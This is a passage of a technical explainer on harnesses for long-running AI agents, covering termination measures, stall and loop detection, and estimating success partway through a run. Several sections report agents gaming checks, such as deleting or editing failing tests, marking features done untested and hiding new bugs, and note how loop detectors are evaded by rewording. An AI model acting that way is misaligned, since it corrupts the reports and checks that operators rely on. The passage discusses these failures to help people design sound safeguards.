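The measure can rise when the agent finds more work. While converting the second module, it might discover a fourth that also uses the old library, which takes the pair from (2, 9) to (3, 9). To handle this, the harness can allow five additions and put the number remaining at the front of the list. The discovery then takes (5, 2, 9) to (4, 3, 9), which is a fall because the first number dropped. Once the allowance is used up, the agent has to report that the task is larger than planned.

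Splitting an item into smaller ones doesn't need an allowance. If the harness compares the numbers of large, medium and small items in that order, splitting one large item into four medium ones lowers the measure from (1, 0, 0) to (0, 4, 0). The measure falls however many pieces there are, as long as the agent can't relabel a medium item as large.

Repairs can also undo one another. A rule against reopening prevents this by rejecting any change that breaks a passing test. If each accepted change must also repair at least one test, 12 failing tests allow at most 12 accepted changes. A much weaker rule, forbidding only a return to an earlier pattern of passes and failures, would allow up to 4,095 changes, because 12 tests have 4,096 possible patterns. The strict rule should apply only between conversions, because it would have blocked the first conversion in the table, which was right even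 though it broke tests.

Some steps have uncertain effects, because a network fails at times or because the model's repairs work only some of the time. A limit on retries keeps such a run finite, and how the harness shares out the retries matters a great deal. Suppose each attempt to repair a test succeeds half the time, independently of the others. With three attempts for each of the 12 tests, the agent makes at most 36 attempts, and the chance that it repairs every test is

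(1 − 0.5³)¹² ≈ 0.20

If the tests share a pool of 36 attempts instead, the chance is about 0.99, because tests that need only one attempt leave more for the others. Both rules end the work after at most 36 attempts. In practice, though, the agent often can't repair a test that has failed five times, and such a test could use up the whole pool. Adding a generous cap per test, such as eight attempts, prevents this while still letting harder tests use attempts that the others didn't need.

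### Checklists of features

A request such as "build a clone of claude.ai" contains nothing to count. Anthropic's guide *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) describes how to create a count. A first agent expands the request into a list of features, each with instructions for testing it, and marks them all as failing. The list for the claude.ai clone had over 200 features. Later agents work on the features, but the only part of the list they may change is the field that records whether a feature passes. The number of failing features is then a variant, provided that every session lowers it.

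Anthropic introduced the list because of two recurring failures. Agents tried to build the whole application at once and, halfway through, ran out of context, the limited amount of text a model can work with. Later in a project, a new agent with no memory of the earlier sessions would see that much of the application existed and declare the job done. The list makes that claim easy to check, because any entry marked as failing means the job isn't done.

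Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, its guidance for current models, gives an example file of 200 tests, of which 150 pass, 25 fail and 25 have not been started. Counting the failing and unstarted tests separately helps, because when an agent starts work on a new test, the number of unfinished tests stays at 50, but the pair (not started, failing) falls from (25, 25) to (24, 26) if the first number is compared first.

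A "passing" mark records the result of an earlier check and may be out of date. According to a summary of *Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents*, the agent therefore runs a basic test of the whole application in each session before adding anything new. The summary also reports that agents had marked features as complete without testing them end to end.

In a follow-up in March 2026, Anthropic described a planning agent that turned a one-sentence request for a video game maker into 16 features spread over ten stages. Without the planner, the coding agent built a less complete application. Before each stage, the coding agent and a separate evaluating agent agreed on what would count as done. The third stage had 27 criteria, and the stage failed if any grade fell below its threshold.

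Anthropic later dropped the stages for a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, and moved the evaluation to the end of the run. This made the harness simpler, but a single evaluation cannot show whether the remaining work is falling during the run.

### Lowering the count without doing the work

An agent can lower the pair by deleting the failing tests as well as by repairing them, and the proof that the run ends holds either way. Anthropic advises users to remind the model that "it is unacceptable to remove or edit tests", and warns that Claude can focus too heavily on making tests pass.

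The harness can also define the count so that deletion doesn't help. It saves the list of 12 tests at the start and computes

work remaining = 12 − (number of the original tests that pass)

A deleted test does not pass, so it still counts as work remaining. Catching weakened tests or hard-coded answers requires checks the agent cannot alter.

The cap on new items also gives the agent a reason not to record new bugs it finds, because each one uses up part of its allowance. If the operator judges the agent by how fast the list shrinks, the agent has a second reason to leave them out. The operator can remove the second reason by scoring the agent only on the items that were on the list at the start.

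### Rewarding progress in training

An agent trained on a flawed measure can learn bad habits from it. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trying actions and receiving rewards. Learning is slow if the only reward comes at the end of a long task, so designers often add rewards for getting closer to the goal, a practice called reward shaping.

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, rewarded an agent for driving a bicycle towards a goal but did not punish it for driving away. The agent learned to drive in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, because it was rewarded for the part of each circle that led towards the goal and was not penalised for the way back.

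Klassen (2016), in lecture slides titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, reduces the problem to a row of four positions with a goal at the right-hand end. Each move between positions gives a reward of −1, and the move into the goal gives 100. The designer adds a bonus of 3 for each move to the right between positions. One move right and one move left then earn (−1 + 3) − 1 = 1. Going straight from the left-hand end to the goal earns 3 × 2 + 100 = 106, but an agent can exceed this or any other fixed total by moving back and forth for long enough.

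The solution comes from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. The designer gives every state *s* a number Φ(*s*), its potential, and makes the extra reward for a move equal to the change in potential:

F = Φ(state after the move) − Φ(state before it)

On a cycle through states A, B and C and back to A, the extra rewards add up to

(Φ(B) − Φ(A)) + (Φ(C) − Φ(B)) + (Φ(A) − Φ(C)) = 0

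Over a cycle of any length, each potential is added once and subtracted once, so the bonuses sum to zero. In Klassen's row, the four positions have potentials 0, 3, 6 and 9. A move right earns an extra 3 and a move left loses 3, so going back and forth lowers the total reward by 2, as it did before the designer added the bonus. An agent whose potential is the number of passing tests gains nothing overall by breaking a test and repairing it.

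The same cancellation explains why this kind of reward doesn't change which strategy is best. Over a whole run, the extra rewards add up to Φ(end) − Φ(start), whatever route the agent took. When later rewards count as much as earlier ones, the theorem assumes that every run ends in the same final state, so every strategy receives the same extra amount and their ranking stays the same. When each further step multiplies the value of a reward by a discount factor γ below 1, the extra reward becomes γΦ(after) − Φ(before), and the terms cancel in a similar way.

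Real agents' runs end in different states, some with 11 tests passing and some with none. To keep the guarantee, the designer has to treat all endings as one final state with potential 0, which takes back the progress reward at the end. Suppose getting all 12 tests to pass earns a reward of 100, and each passing test adds 10 to the potential. A cautious strategy always gets exactly 11 tests to pass. A bold one gets all 12 to pass in 5 percent of runs and none in the rest.

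| Reward | Cautious | Bold |
|---|---|---|
| Full repair only | 0 | 5 |
| With progress reward, kept at the end | 110 | 11 |
| With progress reward, taken back at the end | 0 | 5 |

Keeping the progress reward reverses the ranking. A designer who does value 11 repaired tests should include that value in the main reward, where the choice is visible.

A reward that the agent has to give back can still speed up learning, because it arrives earlier than the main reward. Ng and colleagues tested this in a grid where the agent had to collect numbered flags in order before going to the goal. Their potential depended on how many flags the agent had collected, much like a feature checklist, and the agent learned substantially faster. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that such a reward has the same effect on learning as adding the potential to the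 agent's initial estimates of how good each state is. The potential therefore guides early learning, and later experience can correct it where it is wrong.

The theorem guarantees only that shaping does not change which strategies are best under the main reward. If the agent gets the main reward for having no failing tests, and deleting them is the easiest way to get there, deletion is the best strategy with or without shaping. If the main reward comes from a sound check of the software and only the potential counts failing tests, deletion earns an early bonus that the agent loses at the end. This misleading potential can slow learning, but it doesn't change which strategy is best.

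Many agent loops have no main reward and accept any change that improves a score. Park and Choi describe one such loop, which ran in a real deployment for six weeks and 61 cycles. It scored new analysis as progress and accepted every cycle it evaluated, while the real-world results stagnated. This is a single case without a control, but it shows a failure that the cancellation argument does not cover. The agent could keep scoring without going in circles, because it could always write another analysis.

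## Detecting a stall from scores and repeated actions

Many tasks have no measure that a harness can force to decrease, but every run leaves a record of actions, and often of scores, that it can monitor. A stall is a period in which a measured score does not improve by more than noise would explain. It is evidence, but not proof, that the agent is stuck, because the run may still recover. The oldest tests for a stall come from numerical optimisation, where a program has to decide when to stop searching for a better answer.

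### When an optimiser stops

An optimiser looks for the point x at which a function f, such as the cost of a design, is lowest. It moves from one point, xₖ, to the next, xₖ₊₁, and usually stops when one of these conditions holds:

- small gradient: ‖∇f(xₖ)‖ ≤ ε
- small step: ‖xₖ₊₁ − xₖ‖ ≤ ε(1 + ‖xₖ‖)
- small relative improvement: f(xₖ) − f(xₖ₊₁) ≤ ε(1 + |f(xₖ)|)

The gradient ∇f is the slope of f in its steepest direction, the double bars mean length, and ε is a small tolerance that the user sets.

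A small gradient means no tiny move from xₖ would help much. This is true at the lowest point, but also on top of a hill or on a level stretch halfway down. For example, x³ has slope zero at x = 0, yet it falls without limit to the left.

An optimiser may take small steps even when it is far from the lowest point. If it moves by 1/2, then 1/4, then 1/8 and so on, it never gets further than 1 from its starting point, even if the lowest point is 10 away. Small improvements can also add up. Gains of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on eventually drop below any positive tolerance, but their sum grows without limit. The thousandth gain is only 0.001, but the next 1,700 or so add about 1 in total.

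An agent rarely has a gradient, but it can approximate one by trying several small changes. If none raises the score, that shows only that the score is flat nearby. *Failing to Explore* (2026) gives an example in HillSearch, a task where a model looks for the highest point of a hidden landscape by choosing where to measure. Models often settled near a local peak early and spent most of their remaining budget measuring around it. Simple scripted strategies did better than the models on every task and budget tested.

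Improvement at every step isn't enough either. Take f(x) = x², which is lowest at 0, and an optimiser that visits 2, −1.5, 1.25, −1.125 and so on, overshooting each time. The values 4, 2.25, 1.56, 1.27 keep falling but never get below 1. Optimisers guard against this with the sufficient-decrease condition, which Larry Armijo published in 1966. A step s must satisfy

f(xₖ + s) ≤ f(xₖ) + c ∇f(xₖ)·s

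where c is a fixed number between 0 and 1. The product ∇f(xₖ)·s is the change that the step would bring if the slope stayed the same all the way, so the step has to achieve at least a fraction c of that. The move from 2 to −1.5 has a slope of 4 and a length of 3.5, which predicts a fall of 14. The actual fall is 1.75, a fraction of 0.125. The next two fractions are 0.083 and 0.05, so with c = 0.1 the optimiser would reject the second step.

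### Comparing the gain with the prediction

A trust-region optimiser builds a simple model of f around the current point and uses it to choose a step. It moves only within the region where it trusts that model. After each step it computes

ρ = (actual improvement) / (predicted improvement)

A common rule shrinks the region when ρ is below 1/4 and enlarges it when ρ is above 3/4 and the step reached the region's edge.

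The same ratio works for an agent that states in advance what a change should achieve. Suppose the coding agent rewrites the date parser, expecting to fix 10 of its 12 failing tests, and fixes 2. A stall check would not flag this, because the score improved. But ρ is 0.2, which suggests that the agent has misunderstood why most of the tests fail. It should make a smaller change next, or look for the cause before changing anything else. An agent that expected to fix 2 tests and fixed 2 would have the same score but ρ = 1, and could carry on.

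The harness has to record the prediction before the agent makes the change, or the agent can adjust the prediction afterwards. An agent can also keep its ratio high by always predicting small improvements. A ratio far above 1 is also a warning, because an agent that fixes 10 tests when it expected to fix 2 doesn't understand the problem either. When the numbers are small, the ratio for a single change is unreliable, so adding up predictions and results over several rounds works better.

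### Patience rules

A patience rule stops a run when the best score so far has not improved by a minimum amount in n steps. Neural network training often uses such rules for early stopping, which ends training when the error on held-out data (examples kept out of training) stops falling. The error on the training examples is unsuitable for this because it can keep falling while the network merely memorises them.

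Lutz Prechelt compared several stopping rules in *Early Stopping – But When?* (1998). One of them uses the generalisation loss,

GL = 100 × (current held-out error / lowest held-out error so far − 1)

and stops when GL exceeds a threshold. If the lowest error was 0.20 and the current one is 0.21, GL is 5. Another rule stops when the held-out error has risen over several successive periods. In 1,296 training runs on 12 problems, the slower rules gave results about 4 percent better on average, but training took about four times as long.

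Evolutionary search needs a more tolerant test because its scores fluctuate. CMA-ES, a widely used evolutionary method, draws a batch of candidate solutions in each generation and shifts its search towards the better ones. Nikolaus Hansen describes its stagnation test, which records the best score and the median score of each generation. The test stops the search if, in both records, the median of the latest 30 percent of values is no better than the median of the earliest 30 percent.

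The histories cover the last fifth of the run, but at least 120 + 30n/λ generations, where n is the number of variables and λ is the batch size. With 10 variables and a batch size of 10, the test compares the median of 45 recent generations with the median of 45 earlier ones, so a single lucky score can't be mistaken for progress. Few agents produce enough scores for a comparison this large.

### How often a healthy run looks stalled

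Suppose a healthy run of the coding agent has an independent 10 percent chance of improving its score at each step. The chance that a given stretch of n steps contains no improvement is then 0.9ⁿ, which is 9.8 percent for 22 steps and 4.7 percent for 29. A patience of 29 steps therefore seems to keep false alarms below 5 percent.

But the harness applies the rule at every step, and a 100-step run contains many overlapping stretches of 29 steps. The last column of this table gives the chance that a healthy run goes long enough without improvement to be stopped.

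| Patience | One given stretch | Anywhere in 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 22 steps | 9.8% | 67% |
| 29 steps | 4.7% | 35% |
| 47 steps | 0.7% | 4.5% |

Keeping false alarms below 5 percent for the whole run takes a patience of 47 steps. An agent that gets stuck would then waste nearly half its budget before the alarm.

The calculation also assumes that the rate of improvement is constant. If the last few tests are harder and a healthy agent improves on only one step in twenty, the chance of 22 steps without improvement rises from 9.8 to 32 percent. A patience that works early in a run may therefore be too short near the end.

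Noise causes the opposite error. If you measure an unchanged program 100 times and the readings vary at random, the best reading so far will rise about four times after the first measurement. Each rise resets the patience counter, although the program hasn't improved.

Averaging helps, but it takes many readings. Suppose that readings have a standard deviation of 3 points and the harness should detect a gain of 2 points. The difference between two averages of k readings has a standard deviation of 3 × √(2/k). For the gain to be twice this standard deviation, the harness needs 18 readings of each version.

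Agents don't seem good at deciding when to repeat a measurement. In *Explore or Confirm?*, Karim and Keon (2026) gave five language models a fixed budget of noisy measurements in a simulated laboratory. Three models spent most of their budget re-testing candidates. On one artificial dataset, another model trusted single readings, and all five made a worse final choice than a basic scripted strategy did. A harness can take this decision away from the agent by fixing the number of repeats in advance.

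### Improvement after a long plateau

In *Grokking* (2022), Power and colleagues reported an extreme case of late improvement. They trained a small neural network on division modulo 97, using half of all possible problems. Within 1,000 training steps it solved those almost perfectly, but it solved very few of the other half until about 100,000 steps, and needed nearly a million to solve them equally well. A patience of 50,000 steps would have ended the training long before that.

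In a similar case from biology, Richard Lenski's laboratory has kept 12 populations of the bacterium *E. coli* since 1988 in a medium containing citrate, which the bacteria could not use as food when oxygen was present. One population began to do so after about 31,500 generations. Blount, Borland and Lenski (2008) then restarted that population from samples frozen at different times and found that the later samples were more likely to evolve the ability again. The chance of evolving the ability had risen during the plateau, but testing for the ability itself would not have shown the increase.

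A better measure can sometimes show such hidden progress. Nanda and colleagues (2023) analyzed a network that had learned modular addition in the same sudden way, and found quantities inside it that changed gradually while its score on new problems was still flat. The two-phase variant also showed progress in the loop with x and y, since it fell even while x was rising.

No fixed patience (the number of steps allowed without improvement) is safe for every process, since a plateau can always last one step longer. The operator can base the patience on the longest plateau in each earlier run that went on to succeed. Those runs must have had their full budget, because if they were stopped after 30 steps without improvement, the records can't include a recovery after 31.

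The number of records also matters. If none of 60 successful runs had a plateau longer than 40 steps, as many as 5 percent of all successful runs could still have one, because at that rate a sample of 60 would include none about one time in twenty.

### Rules for repeated actions

Scores are not always available during a run, but actions are. OpenHands, an open-source platform for coding agents, has a stuck detector that is on by default and can halt a run. It looks at everything since the user's last message and has five rules:

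- The same action produces the same observation four times.
- The same action produces an error three times.
- The agent sends three messages in a row without input from the user or meaningful progress.
- Two pairs of action and observation alternate. The guide gives a threshold of six cycles, while an older copy of the OpenHands code checks the last six steps, which is three cycles.
- The agent repeatedly runs out of context. In the older code this means ten attempts in a row to shorten the history, with nothing in between.

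These rules detect only the simplest loops. An agent that cycles through three commands triggers none of them. The detector also compares the thought behind each action, so an agent that repeats the same command but rewords its reasoning can go undetected.

Other systems use different thresholds. OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, recommends noting a call at two repeats, blocking it at three and stopping the run at six. *Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents* (2026) counts a run as looping if one action occurs five times in a row or makes up at least half of all steps. Detectors with different thresholds will report different loop rates for the same agent.

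A detector can catch longer cycles by storing a hash of each action, a short fingerprint that is the same for identical actions. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the rule that a loop exists if two actions no more than W steps apart have equal hashes. Taken literally, this flags any agent that edits a file, runs the tests, edits again and reruns the tests. The rule is flawed because it considers only the action, and rerunning the tests is sensible if the files have changed.

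### Returning to the same state

If an agent and its environment were fully deterministic, a single return to exactly the same state, including the agent's memory, would prove that the run will loop forever. In practice the full state never repeats, because the agent's history grows with every step. A detector has to compare only part of the state, so a match suggests a loop but doesn't prove it. For the coding agent, the detector could compare hashes of the project's files. If the agent made an edit, undid it and made it again, the same hash would recur.

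*Stop Going in Circles* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) builds this idea into LoopRoute, a method for agents run by Jev, a cheap, fast model that picks from a list of permitted actions without reasoning about them. LoopRoute describes each state by features such as location, inventory and permitted actions, leaving out the history and the step number. If Jev chooses an action it has already taken twice in the same state, LoopRoute blocks that action and lets a language model choose the next two actions.

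Repeated actions were an excellent sign of failure for Jev. Working alone on 100 navigation tasks, it took the same action in the same state at least three times in 64 of them, and solved only 3 of those. It solved all of the other 36. An alarm on the third occurrence would have caught all 61 failures, with false alarms in 3 of the 39 successful runs.

LoopRoute's timing seems to matter too. It solved 99 percent of the navigation tasks, compared with 74 percent when the language model took over at random moments for about the same total number of actions. However, the random takeovers also lasted one action instead of up to two. On 60 other tasks, LoopRoute solved 53 when it allowed either one or two earlier executions and 47 when it allowed three.

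Repetition is a weaker sign of a stall in agents that use a language model throughout. *DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) defines a loop as a repeat of an earlier tool call with the same arguments and the same result. Across six models, 59.5 percent of runs with a loop failed, compared with 33.4 percent of runs without one. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 48 and 12 percent, so more than half of its runs with a loop succeeded.

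Stopping a run at the first alarm can therefore throw away successes. When Chen and colleagues ended the runs of one small model, Qwen3-8B, as soon as a stuck detector fired, its success rate fell from 25.1 to 21.7 percent and its average run from 15.0 to 13.1 steps. It achieved no more successes per step than before. (The drop amounts to about 10 tasks in 300, so chance may account for part of it.)

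Agents also loop because they lose the record of what they have done. To save context, many harnesses replace the older part of an agent's history with a summary. Chen and colleagues found that summarizing raised the share of Qwen3-8B runs containing a loop from 29 to 57 percent. When they deleted the record of the agent's latest call, the agent repeated that call 49 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent when the record was present. A detector should therefore keep its own full log instead of relying on the agent's history.

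### Useful repeats and disguised loops

Some repetition is necessary. An agent waiting for a build to finish has to check its status repeatedly (polling). Of the repeated calls that Chen and colleagues recorded for Qwen3-8B, 30 percent returned new information. A detector that compares results as well as actions avoids flagging such calls as a stall, provided that it compares the whole result. The older OpenHands code compares only the command and its exit code (a number that shows whether it ran without error), so four status checks that report 40, 55, 70 and 85 percent complete would look identical.

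Even a complete comparison will wrongly indicate a stall if the build reports "running" four times in a row. To avoid this, the software company CleverThis excludes commands that only wait when it counts repeats. It also keeps an overall time limit for sessions that hang.

An agent can also repeat itself in different words. It might search for "date parser error", then "error in date parser", then "parser error for dates", and get the same pages each time. *Reducing Redundant Actions in ReAct Agents via Semantic Filtering* describes a filter that turns each query into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and skips queries that are too similar to an earlier one. The filter improved answers by up to 10 percent on a sample of questions.

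*Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* applies a simpler test to an agent's written reasoning. It flags two consecutive steps if their Jaccard similarity, the number of distinct words they share divided by the number of distinct words in the two together, is above 75 percent. If each step has ten distinct words, the test flags them when they share nine (9/11, or 82 percent) but not when they share eight (8/12, or 67 percent), so changing two words is enough to avoid the flag.

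Actions with similar wording can also differ in important ways. For example, changing a 1 to a 0 in a long command may be the only repair needed. Shrivastava (2026), in *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops*, proposes ending a loop between a writing agent and a criticising agent based on the meaning of the drafts. A fixed number of rounds is too many for easy tasks and too few for hard ones. The proposed method resembles the optimiser's small-step test and has the same weakness, because a draft can stop changing while it is still wrong.

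An agent can stop repeating itself and still be stalled. Yu and colleagues tried a version without a language model, in which Jev had to take its next-best action whenever it was about to repeat itself. On the navigation tasks, the number of actions repeated beyond the limit fell from 5,462 to 42, but Jev still solved only 62 percent of the tasks. In the others it wandered, which a loop detector can't detect.

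An agent can have a low repetition rate because it gives up early. Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to avoid loops, and the share of runs with a loop fell from 57 to 6 percent. The average run also shrank from 15 steps to fewer than 5, while the success rate barely changed, from 25.1 to 25.9 percent. Larger models did succeed more often after the same training. *LAMB* (2026) makes a similar point about a rival method in which only 4.7 percent of actions were redundant. That method solved just 61.5 percent of its tasks and often stopped early on the complex ones, where redundant actions usually accumulate.

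### Scoring redundant moves

Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration and Exploitation Errors Are Measurable for Language Model Agents*, wanted to detect wandering as well as exact loops. Their agents move around a partly visible grid, where they must find certain cells and complete the tasks there in a permitted order. Entering a new cell or completing a task counts as progress, and all moves since the last progress form a no-progress stretch.

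For each stretch, Park and colleagues compute a stale score, S = c + e + n, from the cells the agent has visited and the connections it has used between them:

- c = connections − cells + 1, which is the number of separate closed loops in the agent's path.
- e counts every use of a connection after the second.
- n counts every visit to a cell after the second.

They allow two uses of a connection because a good explorer may have to enter a dead end and come back out. If an agent moves back and forth between cells A and B, the first two moves don't raise S. The third move exceeds the two allowed uses and raises S to 1, and every later move raises it further. An agent that walks around a block of four explored cells closes a loop on its fourth move, which also raises S by 1.

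A move counts as an error if it brings the agent no closer to any unexplored cell or any task that is ready. An agent halfway between two useful targets can step back and forth forever without making an error under this rule, because every move brings it closer to one of them. The stale score, which rises during such a loop, catches the cases this rule misses.

Across 13 models, this measure was closely related to success. Park and colleagues separate errors made when the agent needed to explore from errors made when it already knew of something useful to do. The logarithm of the exploration error rate accounted for 94.7 percent of the variation in success rates, while the other kind of error accounted for 0.6 percent. The relationship is partly due to the design of the test, because an agent can't complete tasks it hasn't found. The analysis also compares whole models, so it doesn't show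 how well a rising score predicts that a particular run will fail.

The measure needs a map of which moves are useful, and nobody can draw one in advance for a software project. Reading the same file three times may be redundant, or the agent may have learned something in between that makes the file worth rereading.

### Switching to diagnosis after several poor steps

A harness can do without a map by having a language model judge each step. *ReflexGrad* (Kadu and Krishnan, 2025), presented at a 2026 workshop of the machine-learning conference ICML, does this for household tasks in a text-based game. The model scores each step from 0 to 10 for progress towards the goal. While things go well, the agent makes small adjustments to its instructions every three steps. After five scores in a row below 4, it stops adjusting, looks for the underlying cause and writes a short plan, which it follows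 without interruption for five steps.

In one run, the agent had to heat a tomato and put it in a cabinet. It tried to use the stove, and its first four steps scored 2, 2, 1 and 1. The diagnosis at the fifth step was that heating requires a microwave in this game. The next four steps scored 6, 7, 8 and 9, and the agent finished the task.

Kadu and Krishnan ran 134 tasks ten times with each of two models, with a limit of 15 steps per task.

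| Set-up | GPT-5 | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither method | 46.3% | 35.1% |
| Diagnosis only | 53.0% | 42.5% |
| Small adjustments only | 69.4% | 61.2% |
| Both, with the switch | 88.1% | 75.4% |

Using both the switch and the small adjustments raised success by 19 and 14 percentage points over the adjustments alone. The exact thresholds mattered little. With GPT-5, changing the required number of low scores to three or seven, or the cut-off to 3 or 7, left success at or above 84.3 percent. Waiting for five low scores uses a third of the 15-step limit, though, so an agent can do it only once or twice.

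Requiring five low scores in a row prevents a single low score from triggering a diagnosis, but one overrated step restarts the count and delays the diagnosis. The scoring model overrated about 3 percent of steps. If those errors are independent, the chance of at least one in five steps is 1 − 0.97⁵, or about 14 percent. Kadu and Krishnan trace 4 of 33 failures with Qwen-3-8B to repeated overrating.

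In 21 of the other failures, the agent lacked a fact about the game. The diagnosis could show that the food was not getting hot, but the agent did not know that it needed the microwave. Deciding how to respond to an alarm is a separate problem from detecting the stall.

Neither consecutive low scores nor repeated actions warn of a sudden, irreversible mistake. In Yu and colleagues' cooking games, GPT-6-Astra won all 100 when it chose every action, but 83 when it took over only after Jev repeated itself. Each of the 17 losses followed an irreversible action by Jev, such as destroying an ingredient the recipe needed.

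### The tests compared

| Test | What it catches | What it misses | Causes of false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small gradient, or no small change helps | A score that is flat nearby | Better answers further away | Level stretches on the way down |
| Small step | A search that has nearly stopped moving | Large moves that achieve nothing | Cautious but useful steps |
| Small relative improvement | Gains too small to matter | Steady gains on a proxy | Slow progress that adds up |
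| Sufficient decrease | Gains far below what the slope predicts | A poor local optimum | Strongly curved functions |
| Trust-region ratio | A wrong picture of the problem | Agents that predict little | Small numbers and noisy results |
| Patience rule | A long period without a new best score | Stalls in which noise produces new records | Late improvement, repeated testing |
| Comparison of medians (CMA-ES) | A lack of any trend despite noisy scores | Stalls in short runs | Long plateaus |
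| Same action, same result | Simple loops | Longer cycles, reworded thoughts | Polling |
| Same action, same partial state | Loops of any length | Wandering, irreversible mistakes | Changes in the part left out |
| Similar wording or meaning | Reworded loops | The same idea in very different words | Small but important changes |
| Stale score | Going over explored ground | Tasks that have no map | Revisits with a new purpose |
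| Several low progress scores in a row | A failing approach without exact repeats | Steps that the scoring model overrates | Necessary groundwork that scores low |

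## Estimating the chance of success partway through a task

A stall means a score has stopped improving, but whoever runs the agent usually wants to know whether the run can still succeed. A separate estimator gives the probability of success without relying on the agent's stated confidence. It can be a measurement procedure or a model trained on earlier runs.

### Letting the agent continue many times

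The most direct method follows the definition of success probability. The operator saves the state, lets the agent continue from it many times with the remaining budget, and counts the successes. Suppose the coding agent is at step 50 of 100 and 6 of 20 continuations succeed. The estimate is 6/20 = 0.30, and its standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance, is

√(0.3 × 0.7 / 20) ≈ 0.10

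The 95 percent confidence interval for the chance of success runs from about 0.15 to 0.52, so the agent may be likely to fail or may have an even chance. The 20 continuations can use 1,000 steps, ten times the budget of the original run. Halving the error takes four times as many continuations.

Measuring the effect of a single step takes more computation because it requires one estimate before the step and another after it. If the probability of success is about 0.3 and the step changes it by 0.1, each estimate needs about 170 continuations for the change to be twice its standard error.

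In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) measured the probability of success at different steps of 47 failed runs of a coding agent. To restore the state at a step, they started a fresh copy of the software environment, repeated the recorded commands and compared every output with the record. The agent then continued from that step with its earlier messages and whatever remained of its 100 steps. They ran 8 continuations from every fifth or tenth step, and more where the success rate fell. Each failed run still required 331 continuations on average.

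In one run, 9 of 32 continuations from just before step 6 succeeded, and none of 32 from just after it did. The agent only ran a search at that step, but the search led it to the wrong part of the code. The largest drop in the success rate came at or before the agent's first edit in 35 of the 47 runs. In 30 of them, no single step accounted for half of the total drop.

Part of a late drop in the estimated chance of success can come from the shrinking step budget. Shen and colleagues repeated the first measurements on ten runs, this time allowing the full 100 steps at every point. The largest drop stayed within three steps of its earlier position in only six of the ten runs.

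About a quarter of the runs could not be replayed, because their commands printed different values each time. Saving the state during the run avoids this problem. *RippleCP* (2026) reports averages of 4.4 seconds to save a coding agent's state and 9.7 seconds to restore it, but the saved state leaves out running programs. *SPROUT* (2026) describes a method that saves the whole file system and the matching conversation after every turn. This method forbids background programs, so none are lost. Neither method can take back an email the agent has sent.

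Early estimates take the most compute, because more of the task remains. *Safety Signals to Verify NetOps Agents with Action-Level Granularity* (2026), which studies agents that repair computer networks, reports 618 continuations per GPU-hour from late turns but 17.8 from the first three. An operator can save some of this compute by running more continuations for close cases than for clear ones. *RESCUE* (2026), which works with robots, starts with 4 continuations per state and raises the number to 16 only near the decision threshold.

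### Learning from past outcomes

A trained estimator takes much less computation to use. In reinforcement learning, a value function gives the expected future reward from a state. If success earns 1 and everything else earns 0, this is the probability of success.

The simplest way to train one is to label every step of a finished run with the run's outcome and minimise the squared error between the model's output and the label. Suppose the model can't tell 100 states apart, and 30 of them led to success. If it outputs v for all of them, the average error is

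0.3 × (1 − v)² + 0.7 × v²

which is smallest at v = 0.3, the success rate. One caution is that 500 runs of 60 steps give 30,000 labelled steps but only 500 outcomes, so the data set is smaller than it looks.

In *StopLoss*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained small language models this way on coding runs from 4,867 tasks. The models read the step number and the last three actions with their results. Training raised one model's average AUROC on SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of software bugs, from 0.491, which is about chance, to 0.606, which is only a little better. This comparison grouped moments at which runs had spent similar amounts, so the model couldn't score well just by flagging expensive runs. A check by five such models together cost about $0.00024.

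Temporal-difference learning uses the estimator's own later outputs as labels. If the estimate is 0.4 at one step and 0.7 at the next, training moves the first estimate towards the second, and it moves the last estimate towards the actual outcome. *AgentPRM* (Xi, Liao and colleagues, 2025) used a version of this for agents to avoid running repeated continuations. It also describes an older rule that labels a step as 1 if any continuation from it succeeds. With 8 continuations and a true success probability of 0.3, that rule labels 94 percent of such steps as 1 (1 − 0.7⁸), so a model trained on these labels greatly overestimates the chance that a single run succeeds.

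An estimator that predicts outcomes well can still be poor at judging single steps. The network-repair researchers trained a classifier that predicted eventual repair with an AUROC of 0.826. When an action brought the network closer to repair or further from it, the classifier's estimate moved in the right direction only 58.6 percent of the time. Subtracting one estimate from the next removes most of what they share but leaves their errors, which can easily be larger than the effect of one action.

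### Scoring each step

Models that score every step are called process reward models. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) points out that the name covers both models that judge whether a step is correct and models that estimate the chance of eventual success. Judging correctness makes sense for a line of a mathematical proof, but it is less useful for an agent, which can often go back after clicking the wrong button.

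Shen and colleagues compared the two ideas by asking four language models to mark the first mistake in each of the 47 failed runs. The success probability did not drop at 66 percent of the marked steps. The two newest models also marked a mistake in 8 of 10 successful runs. An error that a reader can see may not have hurt the agent's chance of success, and the search that ruined the run above looked harmless.

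For mathematical reasoning, Setlur and colleagues proposed defining a step's progress as the change it makes in the probability of success. This definition does not require judging whether the step is correct, and it separates a good step from a good starting position. Suppose one step lowers the probability from 0.60 to 0.55 and another raises it from 0.30 to 0.50. A search that keeps the step with the highest resulting probability would keep the first, even though that step made success less likely. Setlur and colleagues therefore ranked steps by a weighted sum of the probability and the change. Searching this way gave over 8 percent higher accuracy than generating complete solutions and picking the best.

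Xi and colleagues extended the idea to agents by training a model to predict both the success probability ("promise") and its change from one step to the next ("progress"). An agent may have to leave a page to log in before it can post a comment there, which takes it further from the page but not from the goal. This model guided a search that kept 8 partial runs at a time and tried 8 next actions from each. With the small model Qwen2.5-3B as the agent, the search solved 76.0 percent of online shopping tasks, compared with 54.5 percent using a model of promise alone. On a crafting game the figures were 56.7 and 44.3 percent, and on a grid game 89.8 and 89.1 percent.

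### Whose continuation to assume

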